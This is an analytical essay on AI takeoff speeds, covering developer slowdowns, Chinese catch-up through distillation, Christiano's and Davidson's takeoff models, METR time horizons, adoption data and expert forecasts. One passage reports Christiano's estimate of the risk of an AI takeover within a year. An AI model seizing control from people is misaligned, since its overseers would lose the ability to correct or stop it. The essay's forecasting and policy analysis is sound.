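Some critics think the restraint served the companies' own interests. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several cynical explanations. Leading developers may want to keep newcomers out, cut their spending before selling shares or save scarce chips. There is some evidence of a chip shortage at OpenAI, which stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because GPT-6 Astra was using so much compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company with a shortage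 can recover part of the cost of a training pause by using the freed chips to serve waiting customers.

Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining would have started without the delay or when it will start now. Anthropic's new products also came out on time before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

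Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that no company will actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they ..." Sputnik is Russian state media and took the remark from a Chinese state newspaper, so neither source is neutral. But his description of the incentive matches Gan's model, in which each developer gains from a rule that binds its rivals and would gain more by secretly breaking it.

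A common rule could be useful even if its supporters have commercial motives. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This would protect Anthropic's lead if it had one, but it would also slow the race if inspectors could enforce it. On the record so far, developers seem able to restrain themselves for weeks at a time, and a little longer when they are only delaying a release. They have not shown that they can do so for years while rivals continue, and both companies imply that they doubt it by asking for common rules. An agreement to slow research could also raise problems under competition law, which usually forbids rivals from restricting output together.

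### How Chinese developers would respond

A rule that binds only American companies leaves their Chinese rivals free to catch up. Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. There will never be a good time to slow down if every lead seems too small.

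In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. The analysis estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders so closely. They can train their models on the output of better ones, which is called distillation, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. They would lose much of this help if the leaders slowed down.

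ChinaTalk's analysis considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American developers limit their compute or their use of AI in research. They have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving their compute would shorten that lead by roughly three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the second, American developers keep building models but wait longer to release them. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow.

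These estimates depend heavily on how much Chinese developers gain by following, which nobody can observe directly. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which gives Chinese developers useful training data in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

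*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Both numbers are inputs from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not provide independent support for ChinaTalk. It uses them to estimate that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader.

American controls on chips could slow Chinese developers more than any example of restraint. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits their access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Zhipu was already late with its next model, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Smaller Chinese developers have little freedom to slow down by choice. They make no profit and have to keep releasing models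 to raise money, as Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains.

The two countries could also agree to pause together, but the agreement would become harder to maintain over time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Each side then has less time to detect cheating and respond, so both must spend more on inspections. With his assumed costs, the agreement stays worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

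## Evidence that separates a fast trajectory from a slow one

A delay of a few months matters a great deal if AI research is about to speed itself up, and much less if growth will take until the 2040s. Evidence can distinguish these cases only where we would predict different things for a fast trajectory and a slow one. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about such predictions before ChatGPT existed.

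### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that competition makes progress continuous. Suppose a system that could earn $1 trillion a year will become possible in 2030. A much worse system that does some of the same work will be possible a few years earlier, and might still earn $50 billion a year. Somebody will build it, because a firm that waits for the better one leaves that money to its rivals. By the time the strong system arrives, weaker ones will already have changed the economy.

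He turned this into a test in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* mentions this as one of several competing definitions and describes the concept of takeoff speed as unclear.

World output now grows by 3 to 4% a year, and it would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If the growth rate doubled every year from 5% to 160%, output would more than triple in the four years before the 160% year, and the takeoff would count as slow. If the growth rate instead jumped from 3% to 30% and then to 300% in consecutive years, output would rise by only 42% in the four years before the 300% year, and the takeoff would count as fast. Even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in history.

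Christiano's post said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In a debate about the post (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, measured from the present. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky mainly replied that AI may gain decisive capabilities without first having a large effect on economic output. Regulation and habit could keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, while a developer can use AI in its own research without anyone's permission. Evolution is a possible precedent, since a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans built an industrial economy. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas firms try to make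 each generation of AI as useful as they can.

Whether the trajectory is fast or slow depends largely on how much customers will pay for a system that does only part of the job. Developers have so far sold each generation of models while working on the next, which supports Christiano's view. But the effect on economic output has been small, as Yudkowsky expected. The latest annualised revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $131 billion, or 0.13% of a $100 trillion world economy.

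Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a test that could be settled sooner. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's estimate was at least twice Christiano's, someone who had thought their views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This is a modest change, based on a question about mathematics alone.

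### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now expects much faster progress. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

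According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), two developments in the preceding two months had changed Christiano's mind. AI systems had performed well on research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and there was evidence from METR and Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Christiano added that his clearest past error was expecting slower progress.

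If superintelligence arrived within a year, it would come before any four-year doubling of output. The trajectory could still count as slow under Christiano's test, because robots and factories take time to build, and growth might pass through 20% and 50% on its way to 100%. The test therefore measures how industry expands, which may happen after the dangerous part of the transition. It also can't confirm a fast trajectory until output has doubled in a year, which is too late to help anyone prepare.

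### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) offers a way to estimate the speed in advance. It compares the effective compute needed to train an AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, with the effective compute needed to train one that could do all of it. The gap is the ratio between the two, and a narrow gap means that full automation follows soon after AI becomes economically important.

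If the gap is G powers of ten and effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year, crossing it takes

T = G / g

years. Davidson's central guess for the gap was about ten-thousandfold, so G = 4. Suppose compute for training grows 4.5-fold a year and better software makes it four times as effective. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year, g is 1.26, and the crossing takes 3.2 years. With a tenfold gap, it takes less than ten months. With a gap of 100 million, it takes more than six years.

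In the full model, g rises during the crossing because AI that does part of the work speeds up research on chips and software, and investors spend more as the returns grow. Davidson gave a probability of about 25% that the crossing takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% less than ten.

In March 2025, he thought AI would most likely speed up its own development enough to fit three years of progress into one, and that it might fit in ten, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The 3.2-year crossing would take about 13 months at three times the usual pace and less than four months at ten times. It would take 19 months at the roughly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic.

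Nobody has measured how wide the gap is, but results from inside OpenAI suggest that it isn't very narrow. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on their own completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The rates would probably be closer if all these tasks were about to become automatable at the same time.

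Success rates are also rising quickly. Between March and October 2026, the rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that pace, agents would succeed at these tasks 90% of the time by early 2028. But these rates are averages over the tasks that researchers now give to agents, and the work researchers keep for themselves may be harder to automate.

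The model also assumes that enough compute will eventually produce every ability. If AI lacks an ability that larger training runs don't produce, the gap has no definite size. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

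### Measures of capability

Direct evidence of a fast trajectory would be capability that grows at an increasing rate. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

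The first three measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit them best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The acceleration therefore dates from 2024, before AI did much AI research, so the cause was probably a new way of training and running models rather than the software feedback loop.

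WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not trained their models much for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this index, so it could have missed a change. Epoch AI also warned that the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Gains in other areas may have been smaller.

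Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the straight lines, and it matters a great deal which is right. Suppose an index is now gaining 15 points a year. Over the next six months, it would gain 7.5 points on a straight line and 8.6 on a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in four years. That difference of about one point is too small to detect with a handful of new models. Over three years, however, the index would gain 45 points on the straight line and 180 on the hyperbolic curve.

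Newer results for public models look like the straight line. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The top score therefore rose about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's version of the index, which includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The public index would show such a change only after the newer models are released.

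### The ceiling on time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by plotting its success rate against task length and finding where the rate drops to 50%. If the model solves most of the longest tasks in the suite, the results don't show where that drop occurs. This began to happen in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

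The previous Opus model, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply a doubling time of two months. The doubling time would be two and a half years at the bottom of the newer model's interval, 5.3 hours, and about 20 days at the top. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR again cautioned that estimates at this level were noisy.

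In its November update, METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To run a research programme by itself, AI must decide what is worth studying, so these results are evidence against full automation in the next few months, though they come from only a few kinds of task.

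Witkin's broader criticism, in *Against the METR graph*, is that a computer scores the earlier tasks, they involve no other agents, mistakes have minor consequences, and few require a model to use a limited resource well. METR itself listed these differences from real work. WeirdML does limit one resource, the number of attempts, and it is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. This fits Witkin's argument, but a single index is weak evidence.

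Horizons now differ so much between kinds of work that a single number can mislead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On OpenAI's research tasks, agents succeed at 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours.

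Requiring an 80% success rate cuts Naam's figure for OpenAI's horizon about eightfold, from two hours to 16 minutes, while Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks falls only fourfold, from 16 hours to four. Agents doing real work therefore seem to fail fairly often even at short tasks, for reasons that have less to do with length, such as unclear instructions or missing knowledge of the project. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, overstates real horizons more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if horizons on real work doubled every four months, but he finds that they have been growing much more slowly.

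### Adoption and the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly researchers improve it. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, adopting those products and spreading them through society. Each stage has its own pace, and the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until decades later, when owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and banks, which need evidence that a system is reliable.

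Adoption figures fit this argument. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

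Demirer and colleagues found that even in software, where AI has spread furthest, releases have grown far less than the amount of code. Purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, thezvi reports, but from such a small base that they have had no noticeable effect on the economy as a whole.

AI capabilities can advance quickly even while adoption is slow, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. That is about $50,000 over 21 working days. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code averaged $856 per developer in April, about a sixtieth as much. The figures cover different months and products, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but they suggest how far behind the rest of the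 economy may be.

AI also adds little to output while it does only a small share of all work. If it did a tenth of all work instantly and people moved to the other nine-tenths, output would rise by only 11%. To double output this way, AI would have to take over half of all work. AI developers' revenue is still small. If the two leading developers' combined revenue kept growing 4.7-fold a year, Anthropic's recent rate, it would reach about 3% of today's world output after two years, which is about how much world output grows in an ordinary year.

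80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes a fast takeoff that might barely change daily life at first, while ten million AI systems working as researchers in a data centre improve their own software. Less than a year later there are 300 million smarter ones, which developers put to work on chips, robots and the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours suggests that such systems could spread much faster than earlier technologies because they could take over existing jobs as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that organisations such as hospitals still have to decide whether to trust them.

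In the slower takeoff that 80,000 Hours describes, growth comes mainly from more chips and robots and builds up over 5 to 20 years. It cites one calculation in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would raise output growth to 30% a year. Output would then double in under three years. That would count as slow under Christiano's definition if output had not already doubled within a single year.

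### Eight signs

| Sign | Fast trajectory | Slow trajectory | Latest value | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, public models | yearly gain keeps rising | yearly gain stays steady | about 16 points a year, slightly less than before | slow |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | growth keeps speeding up | growth returns to the earlier rate | 1.9 times the earlier rate | fast |
| Time horizon on benchmarks | doubling time shrinks | doubling time is constant or grows | about four months, but unreliable above 16 hours | both |
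| Agents' success on real research tasks of 4–8 hours | rises to nearly 100% within a year or two | levels off well below | 35%, up from 13% in March | both |
| Tasks that need judgment | soon follow programming | lag for years | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful | slow |
| Spread of success across research tasks | narrow | wide | 25% to 79% at OpenAI | slow |
| Business adoption | low until late | grows for years before the peak | 22% of US firms | both |
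| World output | doubles in one year without a four-year doubling first | doubles over four years first | 3 to 4% growth | both |

Economic signs can't yet distinguish the two trajectories, because both are consistent with little economic effect at this stage. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff. That evidence would become stronger if capability kept rising for several more years without either explosive growth or full automation of AI research.

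Anthropic's index is the most important evidence for a fast trajectory, but a single jump from one unusually large model would raise it too. If scores rise even faster over the next few models, without faster growth in training compute, a single jump will no longer explain the increase. The public index points to a slower trajectory, but it could catch up within months of new releases. The weakness in judgment is harder to dismiss, because training with automatic checks doesn't directly address it.

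### Forecasts and what they define

Forecasters who know these data still disagree, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, shortened its timelines in November after METR's assessment. The blogger thezvi explains the project's two milestones in *Quickly, There's No Time*. An SAR, or superhuman AI researcher, can fully automate AI research and development, and a TED-AI can do all digital tasks. Thezvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says the AI Futures Project puts it higher. Redwood Research's post puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate.

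In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute ran the survey in April and May, before METR's assessment, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

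Benchmark forecasts have been too cautious. Cotra predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year. But forecasts of horizons on real work have been too high, if Naam is right.

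In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agree that this is not a huge difference, and that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

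Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and Kokotajlo's does not, a fast takeoff in 2028 will still be possible, because playing games and folding laundry don't test whether AI can choose a good research question.
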